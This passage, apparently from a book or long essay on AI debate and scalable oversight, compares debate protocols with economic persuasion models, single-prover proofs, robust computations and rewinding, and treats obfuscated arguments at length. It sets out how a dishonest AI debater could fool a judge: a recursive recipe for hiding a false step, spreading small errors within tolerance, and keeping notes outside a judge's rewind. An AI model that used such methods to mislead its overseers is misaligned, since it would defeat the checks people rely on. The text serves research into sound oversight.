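Once the treasurer has finished writing, the results are settled, and the procedure with a complete claim works again. She claims eight passes, the opponent names a line that fails, and the judge checks it. This is the same procedure as the protocol in which the first debater writes out the full transcript. For steps, it relies on two conditions that the persuasion model assumes. A wrong answer must make some line fail, which the argument about the first false step guarantees, and the opponent must be able to find that line.

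### What a pass means

A stated fact passes a listener's check if and only if it is true. A local check of a computed step, however, can pass a false line or fail a true one. In the false-total lie, line seven passes because 79 and 8 make 87, although the true total is 82.

A true line can also fail. Suppose the treasurer writes 68 instead of 63 in line five and then 74 in line six. Line six has the correct total, but it fails because 68 plus 11 is 79. Her two mistakes cancel out, and if she adds correctly from there she ends at 96. Her claim that the club spent at least 90 is true, but she still loses if the opponent names either line. Completeness protects a debater who writes a correct transcript, but not one who reaches the right answer through incorrect steps.

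The judge therefore learns very little from a single pass. Line seven could pass whatever the true total is, because the judge hasn't verified the 79 that went into it. If all eight lines pass, the final total must be right. Checking a fact doesn't depend on checking others in this way, so a listener who has confirmed the fifth receipt knows what the club paid on that occasion, whatever the treasurer wrote elsewhere.

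Checking a step also takes more reading than checking a fact, because the judge needs the step's inputs as well as the line itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a mechanical step depends on only a fixed number of earlier entries, however long the computation is. For a step that requires human judgement, the number of entries may be as large as the length of the question.

### How far a mistake spreads

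If the treasurer misreports the fifth receipt, her reports of the other seven are still true. If she gets the fifth addition wrong, the running totals on lines five through eight are all false, but only line five fails its check.

A judge who could learn the true total at one randomly chosen line would catch the bad addition four times in eight. A judge who makes a local check of a random line catches it one time in eight. To escape the judge who learns true totals, the treasurer should put the bad addition in line eight, where it makes only one total false. A random local check is equally likely to catch a single bad addition on any line.

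An opponent who finds a false total in the middle of a long ledger knows that something went wrong there or earlier, and the halving search relies on this. A false receipt doesn't show that any other receipt is false, because the treasurer could have misreported only that one. Facts can be related. For example, a worker who did well in one job may be more likely to have done well in the other. But lying about one job doesn't make what she says about the other false.

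### Who decides what counts as a step

A speaker who lies about facts has some choice of where to lie. The treasurer could misreport any of the eight receipts, but she can't change how many there are or what each one covers. Someone who writes an argument, however, can often choose where one step ends and the next begins. If the treasurer wrote a single line saying the eight receipts total 101, the judge would have to do all the additions for one local check. If she wrote two lines, giving 43 after four receipts and 101 after eight, the judge would need four additions to check the second.

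She can also spread a mistake over several lines. To turn 96 into 100, she could add 1 too many in each of four lines. This would be a bad choice if the judge checks exactly, because her opponent could challenge any of the four wrong lines. But if the judge accepts errors of 1, all four lines pass and she wins with a false claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix the computation beforehand and give it to both debaters and the judge, so the debaters can't choose the steps. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and supplies a plan. The AI system must search for studies, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks and had no clear flaws, and then run a specified statistical analysis. The debater can't merge these instructions into one vague step.

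In another version, the researcher asks only the question, and the debater has to write the plan and justify it. The fixed computation then begins by checking that every step of the plan is clearly correct. The debater again decides how to divide the argument, but a step that is too large to be clearly correct should fail this check. How well this works depends on the person who judges what is clear.

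### What it costs to find the lie

An opponent who knows every fact from the start, as Glazer and Rubinstein's speaker does, can name a misreported fact without any work. But to find a bad step, he generally has to redo the computation up to that point. In the ledger, he reaches the bad addition after doing five additions himself. In the worst case he needs eight, while the judge needs only one.

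Even with a bank statement showing that the club spent only 96, he would still have to do this work to find out which line to name. If the computation is too long for him to run, he may be sure that the argument is wrong but unable to find the mistake. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The experiments with hidden images do not test this difference. Irving and colleagues wanted to study debaters more capable than the judge, but in 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people, so they gave the debaters more information than the judge instead. The debaters had to decide which pixel to reveal, but they never had to work out its colour. Their success is therefore evidence about disputes over facts, and much weaker evidence that a debater can find a bad step in a long argument.

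### The two models side by side

| Persuasion with one checked fact | Nearest counterpart in debate | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Type (the list of true values) | The input, which determines the correct transcript | Loosely: only the speaker knows the type, but everyone can consult the input |
| Fact | A line of the correct transcript, or the result of a local check | Loosely: the true line costs too much to check, and the debater creates the result |
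| Probability of each type | None | No match |
| Acceptable set | Inputs for which the correct answer is yes | Closely |
| Speaker | The debater who defends the claim | Closely |
| None | The opposing debater | No match in the model with one speaker |
| Message | Transcript | Loosely: a message can take any form, but a transcript needs an entry for every step |
| Check that reveals a true value | Local check | Loosely: a false line can pass and a true one can fail |
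| None | The earlier lines that a step reads, *I*(*t*) | No match |
| Listener's rule | Protocol | Closely: both bind the person who decides |
| Average error probability | Completeness and soundness | Loosely: these hold for every claim separately |
| Free knowledge of the facts | None: the debaters must run the computation | No match |

### Speakers who find it hard to lie

Some economists do treat reasoning as something that takes effort. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) describes a listener who can't check any facts and relies on the difficulty of making up a good lie. He asks several yes-or-no questions and announces a set of rules, called a **codex**. Each rule requires a particular answer to one question if the speaker gives certain answers to others. He accepts any speaker whose answers obey all the rules.

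The speaker in this model starts from her true answers. If they break any rules, she makes the changes that one or more of those rules require and checks whether the new answers pass. If they don't, she returns to her true answers and tries other changes, giving up when none are left. A perfectly rational speaker would instead read the codex and write down answers that satisfy it.

Suppose the listener wants to accept only people who feel positive about all three scenarios or negative about all three. If he announces that the second and third answers must match the first, everyone can pass by repeating her first answer. He does better if he arranges the scenarios in a circle and announces that whenever an answer differs from the one before it, the next answer must match it. The same two sets of answers pass. But a speaker whose true answers are positive, negative and negative breaks this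 rule at just one point in the circle, where it requires her to change the second answer to positive. Her new answers break the rule at a different point. If she kept correcting her answers this way, she would go through four more failing sets and arrive back at the truth. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

They prove that a codex can accept every truthful speaker who deserves it and stop everyone else if and only if every group of unacceptable sets of answers contains a circle. Two unacceptable sets are in the same group if a speaker can get from one to the other by changing one answer at a time without passing through an acceptable set.

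In other cases the listener can succeed only by making some deserving speakers lie. If he wants to accept people who agree with him on at least two of three issues, he can demand agreement on all three and word the rules so that they guide a speaker to exaggerate by exactly one issue. This lets in speakers who agree on two issues but not those who agree on one. Sometimes no codex works. If he wants to accept only speakers whose true answers include exactly one yes out of three, any codex will wrongly accept or reject someone.

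Glazer and Rubinstein tested the idea online with people who had taken a course in game theory. The participants answered three questions about themselves, including whether they were born on an odd or an even day of the month. They then saw six rules and said how they would answer if they badly wanted to enter a lottery whose organisers couldn't check their answers. Two of the eight possible sets of answers obeyed the rules.

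| Participant's true answers | Number of people | Success predicted by the model | Actual success | Median time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the rules | 104 | 100% | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Broke a rule that led to passing answers | 180 | 100% | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Broke only rules that led to failing answers | 261 | 0% | 36% | 317 seconds |

The truth clearly affected how easily people could lie, but the codex was a poor defence. More than a third of the people it should have stopped got through, while random answers would have succeeded a quarter of the time.

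The listener's test resembles a local check because he compares the speaker's answers only with each other, never with the world. But a liar has to work to make her answers consistent, and the listener is safe only if she is bad at it. A computer could try all eight sets of answers immediately. In debate theory, the dishonest debater has unlimited time, and the question is whether the honest one can still keep up.

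With enough questions, even a computer might struggle to find answers that fit all the rules. Glazer and Rubinstein mention Kamien and Zemel, who in 1990 reinterpreted a famous computer science theorem as a result about lying. Deciding whether any set of answers satisfies a long list of arbitrary rules is **NP-complete**, which means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Such a method would also solve a huge number of other problems that researchers have studied for decades.

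Persuading someone with true facts can be hard too. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) argues that choosing which facts to reveal so that a listener's belief in a claim rises above a threshold is an NP-complete problem. *Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) identifies a mistake in the proof. The proof set the threshold at certainty, and that case turns out to be easy. Grastien offers a new proof that the problem is hard in general.

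In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020), the hard part is designing the listener's rule, not finding a mistake in someone else's argument. Even a listener who can commit to a test may be unable to compute a rule reliably close to the best one, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

### Learning without new facts

*Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) comes closer to the judge's situation. It concerns people who have all the data but haven't noticed what follows from them. In one example, Ann thinks Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her to name a war between two democracies. She names England and the United States in 1812, he excludes colonial wars, and she admits that he may have a point. She has changed her mind without Bob telling her any new facts.

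To show why people miss such patterns, Aragones and colleagues consider an economist who wants to explain differences in growth with a small number of variables. She measures success by *R*², the share of the variation in growth that a linear regression on those variables accounts for. There are about 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 13 variables from 100, and a computer that ran ten million regressions a second would need more than 22 years to try them all. But if someone suggests 13 variables, she can find their *R*² with one regression.

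Better methods probably can't avoid this difficulty. Aragones and colleagues prove that, for any required *R*² above zero, deciding whether some set of *k* variables reaches it is NP-complete. Their proof turns any instance of a problem already known to be NP-complete into a regression. That problem is to decide, given some objects and a collection of groups of them, whether one can choose groups so that every object is in exactly one chosen group.

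1. The table of data has one row for each object and one row for each group. The quantity to explain equals 1 in every row.
2. Each group gets two variables. One equals 1 in the group's own row and in the rows of the objects it contains. The other equals 1 only in the group's own row.
3. The regression may use only as many variables as there are groups. To fit every group's own row, it must use exactly one of that group's two variables, with a coefficient of 1.
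4. To fit the objects' rows as well, the chosen groups must include each object exactly once. So a perfect fit exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

(The full proof adds a mirror image of these rows so that every variable averages zero, and rows that no variable can explain so that the result covers values of *R*² below 1.)

Aragones and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational Bayesian changes his mind only when he receives new information. This is why the first translation of the ledger left the listener with nothing to be uncertain about. We can repair the model by letting him assign probabilities to the results of calculations he hasn't done. He might think there is a 60 per cent chance that the receipts come to at least 100, and treat the sum as new information when he learns it. The translation would then have probabilities, but checking the last total would still require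 doing all the additions.

The economist's problem is like a debate in which the first debater proposes a solution that is hard to find and easy to check. But the economist can check the whole solution herself, so she needs no opponent. She would need one if Ann claimed that no 13 variables reach an *R*² of 0.9. Ann can't prove this with one regression, but an opponent who knows 13 variables that do can refute her by running a single regression. Without a better method, the opponent may have to search for 22 years to find them.

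## Can checking one step work without an opponent?

The guarantees of AI debate depend on an opponent who can find a false step and will point it out. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this assumption risky because it requires two equally capable AI systems, one of which argues for the truth. With only one debater, the judge must choose which step to check, and in a long argument he will miss nearly every lie that needs just one false step.

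### One false step among many

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of 100 passages and claims that a careful expert would approve all of them. The judge can show one passage to an expert. If the contract has one bad passage, the judge can't tell it from a good contract unless the expert reads that passage.

The reasoning behind the L-principle, which covers two facts, extends to this case, where the argument has *T* steps. Let *h* be the probability that the judge accepts a fully correct argument. For each step *t*, imagine a liar whose argument is false at that step only. With probability *a*₀ the judge accepts without checking anything, and with probability *aₜ* he checks step *t* and accepts if it passes.

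1. The judge accepts the correct argument with probability *h* = *a*₀ + *a*₁ + … + *a_T*.
2. The liar whose false step is *t* gets the same treatment, except that she fails the check if the judge picks step *t*. He accepts her with probability at least *h* − *aₜ*.
3. Over all *T* liars, these probabilities sum to at least *Th* − (*a*₁ + … + *a_T*). This equals (*T* − 1)*h* + *a*₀, so it is at least (*T* − 1)*h*.
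4. The average liar therefore succeeds with probability at least *h*(*T* − 1)/*T*, and some liar does at least as well as the average.

With *T* = 2, the two liars' chances of success sum to at least *h*. The judge wrongly rejects the correct argument with probability 1 − *h*, so the three error probabilities sum to at least one, which is the L-principle. With *T* = 100, a judge who always accepts correct arguments must accept some liar at least 99 per cent of the time. Even if he rejects half of all correct arguments, some liar succeeds at least 49.5 per cent of the time.

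If a judge checks only one step, no rule does better than choosing that step at random. With *k* different steps checked, the same sum gives *h*(*T* − *k*)/*T*, so a judge who accepts all correct arguments and wants at least an even chance of catching any given liar must check at least half the steps.

### Making one mistake fail almost everywhere

The bound assumes that a liar's argument fails in only one place. If the argument is an ordinary computation and everyone knows the program, the judge can require a format in which a single mistake makes the argument fail almost everywhere.

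For example, the treasurer can encode her ledger's eight running totals in a polynomial instead of listing them. A polynomial is an expression such as 3*t*² − 5*t* + 2, and its degree is the highest power of *t* in it. All arithmetic wraps round at the prime number 1009, as hours wrap round at 12, so *t* can take only 1009 values.

1. The treasurer finds a polynomial *P* of degree at most 8, with *P*(0) = 0 and *P*(*t*) equal to her running total on line *t*. The receipts likewise give a polynomial *R* of degree at most 7.
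2. Line *t* is correct if *P*(*t*) = *P*(*t* − 1) + *R*(*t*). Let *Q*(*t*) be the difference between the two sides. The highest power in *P* cancels out, so *Q* has degree at most 7.
3. A polynomial of degree at most 7 is either zero everywhere or zero at no more than seven values of *t*. If all eight lines are correct, *Q* is zero at eight values, so it is zero at all 1009.
4. If the treasurer writes 68 instead of 63 on line five and adds correctly afterwards, *Q* is zero on the other seven lines and nowhere else.

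In the new format, the addition rule fails at 1002 of the 1009 values, so a random check catches her more than 99 per cent of the time, instead of one time in eight. The judge must also make sure that she fixed *P* before he chose which value to check, and that its degree is at most 8. Working out *R* at a random value takes him as much effort as adding up the receipts, so the method saves no work here, but it does when a computation is much longer than its input.

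Two well-known proof systems use this kind of encoding. In an **interactive proof**, the judge questions a single debater and chooses some of the questions at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recall that interactive proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate can settle. A **probabilistically checkable proof** is a written argument encoded so that the judge can test it by reading a few random places. For any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, the judge can run a useful test by reading three random bits of a suitably encoded solution.

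For ordinary computations, then, an opponent isn't essential but can save the judge time. In the best single-debater protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, the judge's time is roughly proportional to *S*², where *S* is the memory the computation needs. In the halving search, it is roughly proportional to *S*.

Encoding does not expose a lie about a stored fact. Suppose the treasurer reports the fifth receipt as 25 instead of 20 and builds both polynomials from her false list. Her additions are correct, so the rule holds at all 1009 values. To catch the lie, the judge would have to compare her *R* with the true one, but the box contains only eight receipts, so he can't look up a value such as *R*(600). He could calculate it, but only after reading all eight receipts.

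### When a step calls a black box

Human judgement works like a black box. An expert can say whether the fifth passage of a contract is acceptable, but nobody has a program that computes the expert's answers, and nobody can ask about passage 600 of a contract with only 100 passages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive and probabilistically checkable proofs become false once computations can call a black box.

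A result **relativizes** if it holds no matter which black box the computation uses. Chen and colleagues note that the theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE relativizes, so debate still works when the computation uses a black box, where a single prover without an opponent can fail.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no single-debater protocol can provide short proofs for all computations that query a black box whose answers are random but fixed. The result holds even if the debater and the judge exchange many messages, and even if the judge only needs protection from debaters with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues give an intuitive reason that matches the *T*-step bound. If the output depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer.

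In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe the computation behind the impossibility result. It uses a table of random zeros and ones with *m* columns and 2*ᵐ* rows, and each row is labelled with a different string of *m* bits. The debater claims that at least one row contains only zeros. The paper compares each row to a candidate drug molecule, each column to a laboratory test, and a zero to a pass.

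Suppose no such row exists. A liar can pick any row and argue exactly as an honest debater would if that row were all zeros. The judge can't tell her claim from a true one unless he looks in that row, and to do that he must know its label, which is as long as the row itself. The debater's messages therefore can't be much shorter than the list of answers they are meant to replace.

Chiesa and colleagues name two existing ways around this obstacle, an honest opponent and a robust computation, and add a third. If the black box digitally signs each answer, the debater can hand over answers that she could not have forged. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so encoding works again. This suits a database running on trusted hardware, but it is less useful when the black box is a person, because an expert who signs an answer for every passage has to read every passage.

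### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues restrict the computation instead of changing the black box. They represent it as a circuit with added oracle gates that query the black box. The circuit is **ε-robust** if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. Suppose a computation takes 100 people's answers on whether a contract is fair and outputs the majority view. If 70 say yes, changing any ten answers leaves the result the same, but if only 52 say yes, changing five could reverse it.

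Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input, so a majority vote qualifies only if the vote is never close. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires it only on the input the judge is asking about. In both cases, the judge needs to know a safe value of ε before he starts, and the guarantee no longer holds if he overestimates ε.

Changing one answer can also change the questions that follow. For example, an expert's first answer might determine whether the computation treats a document as a sale or a lease. If someone changes that answer and the black box answers all the new questions correctly, the definition counts only one change, even if many later answers differ. A computation with thousands of questions is therefore not robust if its result depends on one early classification.

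Robustness helps because a liar has to give many false answers. Suppose a false conclusion requires at least 10 per cent of the listed answers to be false. One random check misses the lie with probability at most 0.9, and 22 independent checks all miss it with probability at most 0.9²², or about 0.098, so they catch it at least 90 per cent of the time, whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion. If only one answer in 100 were false, the same 22 checks would catch the lie about 20 per cent of the time.

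Sampling answers is not enough by itself, because a debater could list true answers and then make one false step in the ordinary logic. She could also give true answers to questions that never arise in the computation, or change her list after hearing which entries the judge wants to see. Chen and colleagues close these gaps with the following protocol.

1. The debater runs the computation and lists every question and answer. She sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, built so that she can later reveal any entry and prove that it was there.
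2. She convinces the judge that she knows a list that matches the fingerprint, contains the questions that the computation would ask, and leads to the claimed output. This part treats the listed answers as given, so it is an ordinary computation, and known proof methods apply.
3. The judge chooses 2/ε random entries. The debater reveals them, and he puts those questions to the black box himself.

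If ε is 0.1, the judge asks 20 questions. For any ε, if more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that every check passes is at most 1/*e*², or about 13.5 per cent. The protocol also assumes that the debater cannot find two lists with the same fingerprint, so its guarantee covers only debaters who run in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues state that the overall error is at most one half and can be reduced by repeating the protocol.

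They also prove two results for robust computations that hold against debaters with unlimited computing power. One requires that no question depend on an earlier answer. The debater and the judge use an interactive proof in which the judge reads only a few entries of the long list of answers and needs to reject only lists that are far from any acceptable one. If the conclusion is false, robustness guarantees that the true list differs in many places from any list that supports the conclusion, so it is far enough away for the judge to reject.

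The other result allows questions to depend on earlier answers, in *d* successive levels. A liar could then change her account of an early level to fit what she has said about a later one. To prevent this, the debater first sends a checksum for each level, a short summary that always differs between two slightly different lists. The judge then works backwards from the last level to the first.

In the table below, *n* is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of queries the computation makes, and *D* is the length of its longest chain of operations. In the two protocols whose figures include σ, the judge accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^−σ. The figures omit constant factors and most logarithmic factors.

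| Setting | Debaters covered | Judge's questions to the black box | Rounds | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | All | σ/ε | *D* | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, *d* levels of questions | All | σ*d*/ε | *dD* | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust, with cryptography | Polynomial time only | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + *n* |
| Low-degree black box, with cryptography | Polynomial time only | 1 | log *n* | *n* |

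Without cryptography, it is easier to reduce the number of questions the judge asks than the time he spends. Suppose a computation asks a million questions, has *D* = 100 and tolerates 10 per cent of changes. The term εℓ*D* is ten million, more than the number of questions the computation asks. A computation that tolerates 10 per cent of changes also tolerates 0.01 per cent, so the judge can set ε to the smaller figure and cut the term to 10,000. But this raises 1/ε from 10 to 10,000, so he has to ask far more questions.

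### A black box that answers between the questions

The last row of the table covers a **low-degree oracle**, a black box whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. The computation doesn't have to be robust, but the judge must be able to query the polynomial anywhere, including at values that don't correspond to any real question. This removes the difficulty with receipt number 600.

The debater fits a polynomial *G* through her questions, so that *G*(*i*) is question *i*, and a polynomial *F* whose value *F*(*i*) is the black box's answer to that question. She commits to both and proves that the computation reaches the claimed output with these questions and answers. The judge picks a random value *u*, gets *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*) from the debater, and asks the black box whether *F*(*u*) is the right answer to *G*(*u*). One question is enough because if *F* is wrong at any value, it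 is wrong at almost every value. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that a problem called SIS is hard.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the black box might be a database such as the web, because a standard construction turns any database into a polynomial. But the usual formula for the polynomial's value at a new point sums over every entry in the database, so someone the judge trusts would have to do that calculation to answer his single question. No such construction is available for human judgement. Chen and colleagues call their protocol a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might eventually include some human judgements.

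### Rewinding the debater

Guan and colleagues reduce the judge's work for robust computations by using his control over the machine that runs the debater. He can save the debater's state, ask about one entry in its list, restore the saved state, and ask about another. The second answer can't depend on the first question, since the restored debater has no record of it. Cross-examination gets the same benefit from separate copies of the debater, but here the judge asks the questions and there is no opponent.

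The protocol always accepts an honest debater and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, even if the debater has unlimited computing power. It uses no cryptography. The judge reads the circuit once in advance, and after that his time grows roughly with the lengths of the input and output plus 1/ε. The guarantee fails if the AI system can write notes somewhere the judge does not rewind.

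Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on 50 images of handwritten digits. The black box was a six-pixel classifier, like the judge in Irving and colleagues' experiment, and its output was whether the pixels suggested a particular digit. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote. The number of votes ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the judge needed a median of about 76 questions, with an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰.

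The judge took less time than direct evaluation only when the computation had more than about seven million votes. Compared with direct evaluation at the largest size, the judge took about an eighth of the time and the debater took about 60 times as long. The experiment shows that the protocol runs and that the number of questions hardly grows, but not that real tasks are robust, because a majority vote over millions of similar questions is robust by design whenever the vote is lopsided.

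### Verdicts that depend on one comma

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the black box stands for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few different answers would overturn isn't very meaningful. They add that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open how to make this idea precise and which realistic tasks qualify. (Prover-estimator debate, which does have an opponent, also needs a stability condition.)

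The argument is persuasive for conclusions that pool many answers of similar weight, such as whether most of a thousand customer reviews are favourable. It is much weaker for the contract with the misplaced comma, the opening example that Chen and colleagues borrow from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If 99 of the contract's 100 passages are correct, changing the answer about the remaining one changes the verdict. That verdict is fragile but still meaningful, because the comma decides what the parties owe each other.

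Asking more people about each passage does not make the contract robust. Suppose five experts judge each of the 100 passages, the majority decides, and all five would reject the bad passage. A liar has to misreport only three of the 500 answers (0.6 per cent), compared with one of 100 (1 per cent) when one expert judges each passage. The extra experts protect the verdict against an occasional honest mistake, but they make the lie a smaller share of the answers, so 22 random checks would catch it only about 12 per cent of the time.

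An opponent who has found the comma needs only one question, as in the debate protocol where the first debater writes out the full transcript. Without an opponent, the judge could get a robust verdict by asking 100 experts to read the whole contract and taking the majority view. If the experts largely agreed, he could have the AI system predict their opinions and check only a small random sample. But each expert in the sample would still have to read all 100 passages, which is the work the judge was trying to avoid.

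## What happens when no debater can find the false step?

An opponent who knows that the 100-passage contract contains a mistake, but not where, has to guess which passage to name. A debater who wants to mislead the judge can try to put an opponent in the same position with an **obfuscated argument**, a long argument for a false conclusion in which no debater can feasibly find the false step.

Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after more debates in which people argued over physics puzzles. Their rules by then dealt with evasive answers and words that changed meaning halfway through, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal mistake that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, including puzzles about an iceberg, a train on a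 circular track and a ball on a string. The halving search needs an opponent who can say which half of an argument contains the mistake. In these arguments nobody could tell, even at the first split, and the only sure method was to check every claim.

### A number that nobody can factor

A quick calculation can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 must have smaller factors, but the remainder doesn't show that they are 7 and 13. Those are easy to find by trial, but no known method would find the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, in a reasonable time.

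Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims both that no prime factor is below *X* and that none is above it. She chooses *X* so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor RSA-2048.

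The honest debater can say only that one of his opponent's steps is wrong, not which one, and she can say the same about his proof. If the judge checks one step from each argument, his will be correct, and hers almost certainly will be too, because she has split the range into thousands of intervals. The judge can tell the two arguments apart only by checking enough steps to rule out a single mistake. A judge who can check that many steps hardly needs a debate, because both sides could write out their arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

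Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work for long. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a proof about primes are fairly easy to find and factors are not, so a failure to find a mistake means more in his case than in hers. The two researchers found no comparable explanation for the physics arguments. A judge can't identify a liar just because her argument isn't the real reason for her belief, since an experienced physicist who sees an answer by instinct also has to justify it to a layperson in small steps that she never went through herself. The honest and false arguments were also both long, and either kind would fail if one claim failed. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The widest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between near certainty and 96 per cent, and judges often needed to be at least 99 per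 cent confident to side with the honest debater.

### How to hide a mistake from yourself

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false conclusion *F*, a liar chooses a statement *A* that, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, is as likely to be true as false. The liar then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. The liar then defends each claim the same way, using two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*.

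| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If *B*, then *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| If "if *B*, then *A*", then *A* | *A* is false and *B* is false |
| If *C*, then "if *A*, then *F*" | *A* is true and *C* is true |
| If "if *C*, then 'if *A*, then *F*'", then "if *A*, then *F*" | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, whatever the truth about *A*, *B* and *C*, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and each has a less than one in a thousand chance of being false.

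Cross-examination fails here because the liar doesn't know where the mistake is either, so separate copies of her can all answer sincerely and consistently. It does catch a debater who moves a mistake around to suit the attack.

No judge would trust an argument that looked like the last row of the table, so in a physics debate the liar uses claims that sound like an honest debater's. Each claim should be probably true if her answer is right, about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong, and strong enough to support her answer if the judge accepts it. After enough rounds, she either is defending something true or has collected so many useful false claims that she can prove anything.

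### Why nobody can obfuscate a fact

Obfuscation cannot happen in the persuasion models where the opponent knows every fact. He can compare the speaker's list with the true one and see both that her claim is false and which entry to name. Those models have no equivalent of the remainder of 64, which shows that a number is not prime without revealing a factor.

An opponent who has seen only half the receipts may also have to guess, but he could find what he lacks by looking in the box. In the debate over RSA-2048, everyone can already read all 617 digits of the number, and more evidence about the world would not help.

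### What a failed objection is worth

Suppose a false argument has *T* steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The opponent finds the wrong step with probability *q* and otherwise picks a step at random. The judge catches the mistake with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/*T*, which is 0.307 if *T* is 100 and *q* is 0.3. The false argument therefore survives with probability 0.693, while a correct argument always survives if the judge's check is reliable. If correct and false arguments are equally common before the check, the probability that a surviving argument is correct is 1/(1 + 0.693), or about 0.59.

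| Chance that the opponent finds the false step (*q*) | Chance that the judge catches it | Probability that a surviving argument is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the top row, in which the opponent can do no better than random guessing. The theorems for a perfect opponent cover the bottom row. To be 95 per cent sure of a surviving argument, the judge needs an opponent who finds the mistake about 95 per cent of the time. Shortening the argument doesn't help much unless it becomes very short, because nearly all the detection comes from *q*.

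Repeating the debate helps much more if each of the opponent's searches is independent of the others. In that case, ten debates catch the mistake with probability 1 − 0.693¹⁰, or about 0.97. But if the opponent either can or can't find the mistake in a given argument, there is a 0.7 probability that he will never find it, however often he tries. Ten challenges to ten different steps then catch it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. Copies of one AI system seem likely to be closer to the second case, since they share the same blind spots.

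The value of *q* also depends on who wrote the argument. A test on ordinary mistakes might show that an opponent finds 90 per cent of them, but a debater rewarded for winning will look for the kinds of mistakes the opponent misses, so the test would overestimate *q*.

In the game with the hidden photograph, a debater who could refute a claim with a pixel but didn't use it had in effect conceded the claim, but a debater who can't name a false step hasn't conceded anything. The judge still has to rule, and both obvious rules are bad. If an opponent must name a false step to win, liars with obfuscated arguments win and soundness fails. If he can win by saying that there is a mistake somewhere, he can defeat every true argument that is too long to check, and completeness fails. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes said she had always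 seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. That judge would also ignore the honest arguments that look the same.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish only what a random search for mistakes could. The argument must be either short enough for such a search to find a single false step, or robust enough that a false conclusion requires many false steps. In complexity theory terms, debaters with polynomial time can settle only problems in a class called MA, whose answers have proofs short enough to write out in full and check quickly with the help of random choices. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could settle problems in PSPACE or even NEXP.

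### Writing the whole argument out

The 2023 theory of doubly-efficient debate stays within this limit by covering only computations that the honest debater can run in full. The honest argument about RSA-2048 qualifies because the test for primes is short, but the false argument doesn't, because a full transcript would have to rule out every possible factor one by one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the extra work that the doubly-efficient rules require. Suppose an AI system submits a large change to a program and a second one reviews it. In a debate that narrows round by round, the reviewer questions one function, the author traces through it, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library the company has installed. A human can look that up without understanding the rest of the change. Under the doubly-efficient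 rules, the author must first document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

### Putting a probability on every claim

**Prover-estimator debate** keeps the narrowing but no longer asks the opponent to find the mistake. A prover called Alice splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator called Bob only has to say how likely each of them is to be true. Alice then chooses which of them to examine next, and she earns points by showing that Bob's probabilities are wrong. If Bob doesn't know which step is false, the rules let him express that uncertainty in his probabilities.

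1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states a probability that the answer is yes.
2. A trusted random draw produces a yes with Bob's probability. Alice gets an opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
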